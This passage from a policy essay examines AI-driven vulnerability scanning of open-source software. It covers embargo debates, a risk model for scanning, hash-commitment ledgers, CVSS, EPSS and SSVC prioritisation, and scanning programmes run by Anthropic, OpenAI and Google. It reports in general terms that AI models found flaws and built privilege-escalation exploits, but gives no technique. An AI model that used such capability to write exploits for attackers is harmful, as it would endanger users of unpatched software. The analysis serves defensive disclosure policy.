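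Overlapping findings make sense if many people give similar instructions to the same few models and point them at the same well-known projects. But a vendor posting as ROI AI said it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and heard of no duplicates. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant in the discussion, gave that little weight because many overloaded projects no longer tell senders when a report is invalid.

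CyberGym-E2E provides better evidence against a universal rule, because GPT-5.4 usually found a flaw other than the expected one. The 2026 evidence is also based on maintainers' impressions rather than counts over a fixed period, and it comes from projects that everyone scans. Nobody has published a comparable rate for a small library that perhaps only one company has scanned.

### Why the kernel stopped treating AI-found bugs as secret

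The Linux kernel project has changed its rules in response. Its *Security bugs* documentation says anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because the security team has seen several researchers find the same bug at once, often on the same day. The reporter should describe the bug on a public list but leave out the reproducer, the code that triggers it, which maintainers can ask for privately. Anyone unsure whether a bug is a security issue should still report it privately.

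Linus Torvalds defended the change in May, calling AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). Researchers can't see what others have already sent to a private list, which adds to the duplicate reports he was complaining about.

Secrecy also slows repairs. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, opened the oss-security discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) by asking whether AI-found flaws were worth embargoing at all. In a later message he described three problems with secrecy. Handling a flood of reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes early. Developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help with fixes. And keeping reports private left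 the work to a few exhausted specialists when the whole community could have helped.

Tarreau went further, arguing that "Embargoes now play against security" because users are exposed for as long as maintainers wait. He removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, merges it and releases it. Stronger models don't change his view, because an attacker can find the same flaw by running a small model many times. Bachmeyer pointed out that a project gets a duplicate report when a second honest researcher finds a flaw, but may learn that a criminal has found it only from an attack. He suggested that projects treat duplicates as a signal to end an embargo and hurry the fix. In the same discussion, Alan Coopersmith said the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs that handle internet names, seemed to agree.

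### What defenders of embargoes reply

ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under more pressure and help attackers, while private ones let teams work to their own timetable. This is persuasive for a flaw that only one person has found. Even a flaw that several honest people have found may be unknown to most criminals, who could all learn where to look from a public description. The kernel's rule partly deals with this by keeping the reproducer private, but if a model can build an exploit from a patch, it can often build one from a clear description.

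Stanley passed on three replies from colleagues who favoured the existing system. First, they said, some business contracts promise that an AI company won't learn from a customer's prompts. Second, even without such a promise, new data took about six months to reach public models, longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo. Third, scanning takes time and money, so a flaw found by a model may not be easy to find, except for a determined person. The third reply has weakened as prices have dropped. Stanley doubted that every company would keep its promises or that the six-month lag would last. He decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

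Bagnall gave a stronger reason for keeping some coordination. AI makes it easier to write an exploit from a patch, so it matters more that everyone can patch at the same time. He was defending coordinated release of the fix, not a long secret period before one exists. He also doubted that every project needs the same process. At his company, workstations updated curl automatically, but some engineers seemed to spend all their time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a large system for running private clouds. Those engineers need a warning much more than the workstation users do.

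Quiet fixes like Tarreau's also have a drawback. A reply on the list pointed out that removing security details from a change hides its importance from the downstream developers who need to copy it into their own versions. They can't study every change in every project, and they do miss some. Attackers can use a cheap model to read every change, and a small downstream team that doesn't use one may be the last to understand why a particular change mattered.

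The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most critics object to secrecy before a fix exists. The kernel team still allows a delay of up to seven days after a fix is ready, or 14 for a critical bug, but only for the logistics of testing and large-scale rollout. On the distributors' private list, the 14-day limit runs from the first message, whether or not a fix exists, so the kernel team advises reporters to contact the list only once maintainers have accepted a fix. Openwall's records show that in early 2026 an embargo on an OpenStack flaw lasted 11.7 days, and one on flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security feature, lasted 14.15 days, slightly over the 14-day limit.

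When a public model has found a flaw in a heavily scanned project, critics seem to be right that secrecy before the fix does little good. Keeping the flaw secret for a few days after the fix still helps distributors prepare. The evidence for the critics' view is much weaker for obscure projects, where a private report may stay secret for months and a public one would mostly help attackers.

### When a scan lowers risk

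These considerations can be put into a simple model of a single flaw. Define the risk as the probability that an attacker learns of the flaw while it is still unfixed. Suppose that someone else finds it with probability r each year, and that without a scan it would remain in the code for another L years. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it in L years is (1 − r)^L. The risk without a scan is therefore:

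1 − (1 − r)^L

Now suppose that a scan finds the flaw today and the maintainers take T years to fix it. The finding leaks from the scanner, or from somebody it tells, with probability q. The flaw stays secret until the fix only if the finding doesn't leak and nobody else finds it in that time, so the risk with a scan is:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)^T

The scan lowers the risk when the second expression is smaller than the first. Dividing both sides of that inequality by (1 − r)^T gives the condition:

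(1 − q) > (1 − r)^(L − T)

RAND's figures suggest that a vulnerability lasts 7 years and that someone else has a 6% chance of finding it each year, which adds up to a risk of about 35%. If a scan finds the vulnerability first, the fix takes six months and the chance of a leak is 5%, the risk falls to about 8%. The scan would reduce the risk as long as the chance of a leak stayed below about 33%.

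If nobody ever fixes the flaw, T equals L, so the right-hand side of the condition becomes 1 and any chance of a leak makes the scan harmful. In the example, the risk rises from about 35% to 38%.

The 2026 evidence points to a much higher r for some flaws. Bagnall estimated that a third of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once, but he gave no time period. If the period were 90 days, the yearly rate would be about 80%. The table shows the risk for three values of r, with L and q as before.

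| Yearly rediscovery rate | No scan | Scan, fix in 6 months | Scan, fix in 30 days | Scan, no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 35% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| 20% | 79% | 15% | 7% | 80% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 58% | 17% | almost 100% |

Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for scanning, because attackers will probably find the flaw anyway. It also makes a slow fix much more dangerous. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, cutting the repair time from six months to 30 days lowers the chance that someone else finds the flaw before it is fixed by only about three percentage points, but at 80% it lowers that chance by 41 points.

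A finding that sits unreported in a scanner's files belongs in the last column until somebody acts on it. Storing each flaw adds only a few points of risk, and the larger loss is the protection a fix would have given. Since a scan now costs little, a company could avoid some of this by waiting to scan a less important project until its maintainers have time to deal with the results, instead of building up a list that a thief could take.

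### What the model leaves out

The model treats anyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker. Many are honest researchers who would report it, so the real risk is lower than the model's estimate, with or without a scan. The model also assumes that r stays constant, although scanning tools are improving, and that a leak is equally likely however long the finding is stored. In practice, q should grow with T. Nobody has measured q, and it can't be estimated from the known thefts, because nobody knows how many stores have never leaked or have leaked unnoticed.

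L is also a rough guess, because Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stayed out of public view, while L is the time until somebody would have repaired or replaced the code anyway.

A calculation for one flaw also doesn't distinguish scattered leaks from a single large one. If a store holds 10,000 findings and q is 5%, the expected loss is 500 findings, whether 500 leak separately or there is a 5% chance of losing all 10,000 at once. Defenders could probably cope much better with the separate leaks. A central scanner therefore needs a much lower q than the condition alone would require. It can reduce the worst case by splitting its store and deleting unneeded details.

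### Users who do not install the patch

The model also leaves out any danger after the maintainers publish a fix. For users who haven't installed it, the danger may start then, because attackers can study the patch.

Suppose a share s of users still run the old version when an exploit appears, and assume they are certain to be exposed. Everyone else faces a risk of about 8% after a scan, so the average risk is roughly 8% + 92% × s. Under the original assumptions, this exceeds the 35% risk of not scanning once s is above about 30%. If r is 20%, the threshold for s rises to about 75%.

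This test is harsh on scanning, because a flaw that nobody scans for today may still get a patch in a few years, and the same slow users would be exposed then. But it shows why scanning a browser that updates itself should help more than scanning code inside medical devices or factory equipment, whose owners may take years to update. In March 2026, patches were already arriving an average of seven days after exploits, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited by Cybersecurity Dive, so even users who install every patch on the day it appears can be too late.

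Scanners can't make users install updates, but they can give downstream developers the fix before publishing a detailed explanation. They should also release the patch before a working exploit.

### Proving what a scanner knew

Unless a company reveals its findings, outsiders can't tell how many flaws it is holding or whether it told maintainers promptly. A hash commitment partly solves this problem.

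A company can publish a fingerprint of a finding today and the finding itself months later. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a document. The same document always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can work out the document from its fingerprint or find two documents that share one. Once the finding is published, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had already written that exact document when it published the fingerprint.

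Anthropic publishes fingerprints of its findings in a public ledger. It records each finding in a document with a standard layout, so that spacing or field order can't change the fingerprint, which it computes with a function called SHA-3-512 (Anthropic, 2026). The document includes the project, code version, location of the flaw, time of discovery, severity ratings, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw. It also includes the fingerprint of any proof of concept, so the company can commit to the attack code without including the code itself.

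Before Anthropic tells the maintainers, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and the date of the commitment. After the report goes out, it also shows the status, severity and date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, the ledger adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and the full document usually becomes available for checking.

If the document behind a commitment only named a project and a type of flaw, an attacker could work out its contents by computing the fingerprint of every likely combination and seeing which one matched. Anthropic's documents contain long technical descriptions, which make such guessing impractical. But someone who stole a document could use the ledger to prove to a buyer that it was genuine.

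Two scanners also can't use commitments to learn whether they have found the same flaw, because each would describe it in different words and get an unrelated fingerprint. A clearing house that wants to remove duplicates still has to see the findings, or at least some agreed details of them.

The ledger can establish who knew about a flaw by a certain date, which matters if an attack happens while a report is waiting. Once the dates are public, it can also show how long Anthropic waited before telling a maintainer. This proof of timing depends on outsiders keeping copies, since Anthropic controls the website and the dates on it. VulnCheck has been tracking the ledger's growth, which makes it harder to change entries unnoticed.

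A fingerprint can't show that the ledger is complete, because a company could leave out an embarrassing finding without anyone noticing. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the fingerprint remains, but outsiders may never learn what it stood for. An auditor with access to the company's scan logs could check for both problems and look at who had opened the files, which a fingerprint can't record.

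## Which flaws should be fixed first, and who decides

Maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that scans find, so somebody has to choose which to fix first. Most of the methods security teams use to rank flaws are suited to organisations deciding which published patches to install, and some don't work at all on flaws that are still secret.

### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, maintains it. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US government's vulnerability database, gives the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it:

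impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* sets each at 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a limited loss and 0.56 for a serious one. The other four terms are higher when the attack is easier. AV, the attack vector, is 0.85 if the attack works over the internet and 0.55 if the attacker needs local access. AC drops from 0.77 to 0.44 if the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. PR is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, and UI falls from 0.85 to 0.62 if a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

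A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine scores 5.87 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability, a total of 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* labels scores from 9.0 as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and lower scores as low.

The CVSS base score doesn't account for how many people use the software or whether anyone is likely to attack it. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the score measures severity and that people shouldn't use it alone to judge risk.

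### Likelihood of attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks, and its inputs include public exploit code, online discussion and the type of weakness.

*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compared EPSS with a simple rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher on CVSS. An organisation following that rule would have fixed 50.7% of about 239,000 published flaws, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. Attackers exploited only about 6% of the flaws it would have fixed. Fixing just the 6% of flaws with the highest EPSS scores would have covered about as many exploited flaws, and attackers exploited 47% of the flaws in that group. Jacobs helps to build EPSS, and his company sells support for it.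 *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), also from the system's developers, reported that the previous version required one-eighth of the effort of a comparable CVSS strategy.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes a more direct approach. Since 2021, its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue has listed flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence of danger, but it comes too late for the first victims. Many organisations are still slow to act. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

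Both tools depend on a flaw having a CVE record, and most findings don't get one until after maintainers have fixed them. So neither tool can help Anthropic sort its roughly 28,000 unreviewed candidates.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions. In the version CISA (2022) published, the questions are whether attackers have used the flaw or anyone has published a proof of concept, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success would give partial or total control. Another question is how badly an attack would affect essential services and the public's well-being, which includes physical safety and financial security.

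The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means as soon as possible.

CISA's tree has 12 combinations for a flaw with no known attack and no public proof of concept. Nine lead to Track, one to Track*, two to Attend and none to Act. That makes sense for an agency choosing between patches, because flaws that attackers are already using are more urgent. But nearly every new finding from a mass scan has no known attack and no public proof of concept, so the tree would put most of them in the same category.

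### Three flaws, three orders

Suppose a group of companies has lent some engineers to open-source projects, and they could work on any of three flaws. The first is a missing check that lets anyone on the internet take control of a little-used file server. The second lets a malicious file run code if a user opens it in a popular document viewer. The third is in a web library that millions of sites use, and lets anyone read small pieces of fairly unimportant data.

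| | File server | Document viewer | Web library |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Chance of a successful attack on each installation in a year | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Installations | 20,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Expected successful attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Harm per attack | $1,000 | $500 | $5 |
| Share of users who would install the patch | 50% | 80% | 80% |
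| Hours to write, test and release the fix | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Expected harm prevented per hour of work | $100,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

CVSS alone puts the file server first, then the viewer, then the web library. Multiplying likelihood by reach reverses that order, because the web library would face 500 times as many attacks as the file server. The last row multiplies the expected number of attacks by the harm of each and the share of users who install the patch, then divides by the hours of work. It puts the viewer first, then the file server, then the web library.

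If the engineers have only 20 hours, they can finish fixing the viewer and prevent about $4 million of expected harm over a year. If they followed CVSS, they would finish fixing the file server, which would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and run out of time partway through the viewer. If they started with the web library, they would not finish any of the fixes.

The last method is the best in principle because it counts both the harm and the work, but it also needs the most guesswork. If an attack on the file server cost its owner $2,500 instead of $1,000, it would move to the top. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely for a secret flaw in software whose users are mostly unknown, although a rough estimate is enough when the options differ by a factor of ten. CVSS remains popular partly because an analyst can work out a base score from the code and a description of the flaw.

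### When raters disagree

Even severity, the easiest of these things to judge, depends on who is judging. Anthropic's dashboard compares the ratings that Claude gave 1,868 findings with those of the outside security firms that reviewed them:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
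| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings matched the firms' exactly on 88.0% of findings and came within one level on 97.9%. That is good but less impressive than it sounds, because rating every finding high would have matched the firms 65% of the time. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before choosing their own, that would also have raised the agreement.

Agreement was worst on the most urgent findings. Claude rated 302 as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%. They rated 14 of the rest as low. An engineer working through Claude's critical list would spend almost half the time on flaws that a reviewer considered less serious. Claude underrated fewer findings, giving a lower rating to 19 of the 189 that the firms called critical.

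Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they take account of each project's own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it scans. Maintainers of one project may call a flaw critical when those of another would rate it low. This comparison leaves out the maintainers' own ratings, which can differ even more from Claude's, as curl's experience with Anthropic's scanner suggests.

Claude's ratings are good enough for deciding which findings a person should look at next, but a rating that a maintainer has not confirmed is a poor basis for a deadline. Anthropic's planned disclosure rules give maintainers less time for critical and high-severity flaws, so whoever sets the rating also affects the deadline.

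### Minor flaws that add up

Ranking flaws one at a time can also go wrong when an attacker combines them. In an example from CISA's guide, one flaw in a product lets an attacker run code, but only from inside the victim's network. Another flaw in the same product reveals sensitive information and works from outside. An attacker can use that information to get into the network and then run code there.

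Rated separately, the leak might get only a medium severity rating, and the code-execution flaw might lose points because the attacker has to be on the network already. Together they allow a remote takeover. CISA lets analysts consider such chains when they decide whether an attack can be automated, but they have to know about both flaws.

Maintainers can look for chains of flaws within their own project, but they can't do much about a chain that combines a flaw in their code with a leak in somebody else's library if the leak is still under embargo. An organisation that has scanned hundreds of projects could spot it. This is one of the better arguments for letting somebody see findings from many projects at once, although anyone who stole those findings could look for chains too.

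### One order for everyone

The US government has already decided that a central body should set priorities for fixing flaws. The executive order that led to its Gold Eagle clearing house called for a body that "coordinates and prioritizes remediation", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

One reason to have a central clearing house is to avoid duplicated effort. If six organisations scan the same project and send their own ranked lists, its maintainers have to reconcile them, while another project with a worse flaw may get no help. A clearing house could merge the reports and send engineers where they would do the most good. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubts that this will work well for scanning, because a clearing house can only coordinate its own participants, and other researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers.

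A stronger reason to involve governments is that they follow foreign spies and criminal gangs, and may know which products or industries those groups are targeting. A maintainer with two serious flaws to fix usually doesn't know which one a ransomware gang would prefer. A clearing house could say which to fix first without revealing how it knows. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it was an important job for government. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor thought the private sector was already doing a great job, and that Congress had in any case given the work of raising awareness to CISA.

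### A hospital, a bank and an agency

Moussouris objects that there is no single correct order for fixing flaws. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that any list a clearing house drew up would sometimes be wrong for a hospital, a bank or a federal agency, because each organisation holds the knowledge needed to rank its own flaws. She cites CISA's rules for federal agencies, counting "two and possibly three" of the four criteria as subjective and specific to each organisation.

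Those rules are in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that civilian federal agencies must obey and that CISA encourages others to follow. It sets deadlines for installing patches according to four questions:

- Can someone reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total or only partial control?

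Moussouris's count seems too high. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE record, and Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) notes that agencies have to answer only the first themselves. She has a point about automation, because an organisation's own defences may block an attack that works automatically elsewhere, but the directive treats whether an attack can be automated as a property of the flaw.

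One local answer can still change the order a great deal. The table gives the deadlines for flaws that aren't in the catalogue, taken from the full list in Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

| Type of flaw | Exposed to the internet | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days |
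| Not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Suppose a library that reads image files has a flaw of the type in the top row. A bank uses the library on an isolated web server that resizes customers' profile photos, and a hospital uses it in a scanner on its internal network. If both followed the directive, the bank would have three days to fix the flaw and the hospital would have 60. Yet an attack on the hospital's scanner could hurt patients, while an attack on the bank's server might damage some photos.

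The directive doesn't account for this, but CISA's 2022 decision tree does. If deaths were likely at the hospital, the tree's decision would be Attend for the hospital and only Track for the bank, which reverses the directive's order for who should patch first. Neither of the agency's two methods is obviously wrong, because the bank's server is easier to attack but the hospital has more to lose.

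CISA's approach has a big practical advantage because it lets agencies postpone most of the work. At one large agency that CISA studied, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, CyberScoop reported. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The directive gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

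### Writing patches and installing them

Moussouris is persuasive about installing patches. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* supports the same view. It describes base scores as worst cases that don't reflect any particular system and urges users to add information about their own. A hospital has information that a clearing house in Washington lacks, such as which of its machines keep patients alive.

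Her argument is much weaker when applied to writing patches. Maintainers write one fix for the hospital, the bank and everyone else, so they can't follow a separate order for each user. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* sets out a separate SSVC tree for this job, based on exploitation, the flaw's usefulness to an attacker, technical impact and public safety. It leaves out individual organisations' circumstances.

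Open-source maintainers often can't judge how a flaw affects safety, because they don't know who uses their code. A volunteer may never learn that a medical scanner uses their image library. A central body could collect this information from hospitals and device makers and pass it to maintainers. That would be more useful than a ranked list of flaws without reasons, which maintainers could only trust or ignore.

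Maintainers, users and a central body can each make part of the decision. Maintainers should decide the order within their project, since they do the work and know the code, and users should decide what to install first on their own systems. A central body is best placed to decide how to divide shared engineers and money among projects, and to tell everyone when attackers start using a flaw. It should publish its method so that a low-ranked project can see why it was ranked there and correct any wrong assumption about its users.

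### Whose code gets scanned

A scan has already set priorities before it finds anything, because a project that nobody scans has no findings to rank. OpenSSF tries to measure which projects matter most with an automated score between 0 and 1. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* combines ten measurements, each with a weight w and a threshold T:

score = sum of [w × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))] ÷ sum of the weights

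S is the project's value for a measurement. The logarithms mean that going from 10 contributors to 100 counts for much more than going from 1,000 to 1,090. The number of contributors and the number of dependents have the largest weights, 2 each. The rest cover the project's age, the time since its last update, how many organisations contribute, and how often people commit changes, publish releases and work on issues. The time since the last update has a weight of −1, so a project that nobody has touched for years loses points. The weights add up to 8.5. (Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives a worked example that adds them up to 9.5 by mistake, and so gets 0.841 instead of 0.941.)

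Most of these measurements track activity, so they work poorly for finding important code that nobody looks after. Take two invented libraries, both 20 years old with 50,000 dependents. One has 500 contributors from five organisations, 50 commits a week, 12 releases a year, and hundreds of active issues with about four comments each, and it scores 0.83. The other has ten contributors from one organisation, no commits or releases in three years, and five recently updated issues with one comment each. It scores 0.37, even though a flaw in either would reach the same number of dependents.

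Another list, Census II, used data that commercial scanning vendors had collected in 2020 from applications run by companies and public bodies, so it is closer to a list of the software that paying customers depend on. *Apples and apples?* (Plate, 2022) calculated the criticality score for 1,342 packages on the census and compared these packages with the 200 top-scoring projects in each programming language. The two lists had fairly little overlap. The census packages averaged only 0.45, and one scored 0.02. Part of the reason is that the score can count only open-source dependents, so a library used in thousands of commercial products may look unimportant. The census, meanwhile, leans towards older software.

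The programmes that run or fund scans use a mixture of these ideas:

| Programme | How it chooses projects | Who is likely to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Google's OSS-Fuzz | Projects apply, and need many users or importance to global infrastructure | Projects with nobody to apply |
| Anthropic's own scans | Anthropic picks widely used software | Niche software, however important to its users |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Projects apply, with preference for those that handle untrusted input or have many dependents | New projects, and those already behind on reports |
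| Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF funding project | Started from both Census II and the criticality score | Important projects that neither list captures |
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | Six projects that GitHub's security fund already supported | Everyone outside the fund |

"Widely used" is a vague rule, and Anthropic gives no number of users or dependents to define it. Its dashboard offers some clues about how the rule works in practice. Of the 95 CVE records listed there in early November, 37 belonged to three projects: wolfSSL, an encryption library; FreeRDP, a remote desktop tool; and LibreOffice, an office suite. The records also include smaller projects, such as DHIS2, which health ministries use to manage medical data. They are a skewed sample, however, since they cover only flaws whose details are already public.

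It is reasonable to start with popular projects because they have the most users to protect, and the CyberGym-E2E results suggest that even well-tested ones still contain many flaws. But their maintainers are also the most likely to be swamped, because everyone else is scanning those projects too. Companies that scan the software they use spend their own money and have a good reason to help with repairs, but a coalition that lets members set its priorities will favour the members' software over a library used mainly by schools or small charities.

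Public or charitable money seems best spent on scanning libraries that are widely embedded but get little attention. Fewer people scan them, so a new scan is less likely to repeat earlier work, and no single user may have enough at stake to pay for one. Plate's suggestion to combine a project's importance with its security practices would help find them. OpenSSF's Scorecard rates those practices from 0 to 10 without input from maintainers, using public information such as whether a project protects its main branch from unreviewed changes.

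Anyone who scans a neglected project should also budget for repairs, because unfixed findings mostly add to the list of flaws a thief could steal. If they can't find a maintainer, a distributor or a paid engineer willing to write the patches, they should choose a different project until they can.

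## The case for and against AI companies running the scans

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already decide which projects to scan, who checks the results and when the public learns of a flaw. They also sell security products built on the same models, so they have the means to help but also reasons to put their own interests first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

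In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if an attacker compromised it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Partners see the flaws in their own code first. Quartz (2026) reported that the original terms made them keep findings inside the programme. Anthropic loosened the terms in May, according to Babu (2026) in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, and partners may now tell other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms. The new terms don't require them to share findings, so a partner that finds a flaw in a library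 it shares with competitors could patch its own copy and tell no one.

Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the programme, through Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger never lists flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The hidden part is probably larger. On 6 October, Reuters reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. Two days later, Anthropic counted about 29,000 candidates from its own open-source scans. If the two totals are comparable, outsiders can't check roughly 70% of what the programme has found.

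Also in October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals, creating three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its security products and the free programmes that go with them. The most important of these programmes for shared software is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June 2026 with the security consultancy Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), maintainers first explain what help they want, and Trail of Bits engineers then use OpenAI's models to search the code. The engineers reproduce each finding, check it against the project's threat model, remove duplicates and write patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

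The first participants included Go, Python and curl, which later also joined Anthropic's scanner. OpenAI's undated page *Daybreak* lists 41 projects, 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers have accepted. If each patch fixes one issue, maintainers have accepted fixes for about one issue in six. OpenAI doesn't say how many issues turned out to be real, so this share can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 12%.

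OpenAI's researchers also choose targets themselves. By June they had found hundreds of potential flaws in the Linux kernel and built 24 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. They had confirmed 34 flaws in FreeBSD and reported five exploitable ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets the terms for reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out. OpenAI reports privately and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, with no fixed deadline. The policy lets it publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI may also report a flaw to government agencies, in the United States or elsewhere,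 without asking the maintainer.

### Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google uses two AI tools from its DeepMind laboratory, Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender mainly to repair them. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) says that Google uses both on its own systems, including the Chrome browser. Google also runs Big Sleep on other people's code. According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google reported that it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database built into many other programs, and stopped attempts to exploit it.

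In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When the fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender looks for the underlying cause, writes a patch and tests it (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google then attaches the patch to the private report. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz receive patches unless they opt out or restrict AI-written code. During the trial, Google engineers review each patch.

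This addresses part of FFmpeg's complaint that Google sent volunteers bugs without fixes. Projects also have some say in whether they are scanned, because they have to join OSS-Fuzz first. Their maintainers see the report before the public does, under OSS-Fuzz's usual deadline. With Big Sleep, Google picks the target, so a project may get a report and a deadline it did not request, as FFmpeg did.

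### What the companies do with a head start

The main argument for letting AI companies scan is that they have the strongest models first, so they can search important software before attackers have an equally good tool. The best evidence is that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

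OpenAI found another Firefox flaw during safety tests of GPT-5.5. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody broke into the browser at the contest. If OpenAI is right about the cause, several teams were probably relying on the same flaw, and a criminal might have been relying on it too.

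The companies can also pay for work that volunteers can't. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research staff to the first phase of Patch the Planet, and Anthropic hires six firms to check its findings. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the flaws get fixed. OpenAI was selling a model comparable to Mythos by the end of April, so Anthropic's lead over competitors with safeguards lasted only weeks. Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

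Companies that own their code can benefit from even a short head start. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. By contrast, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

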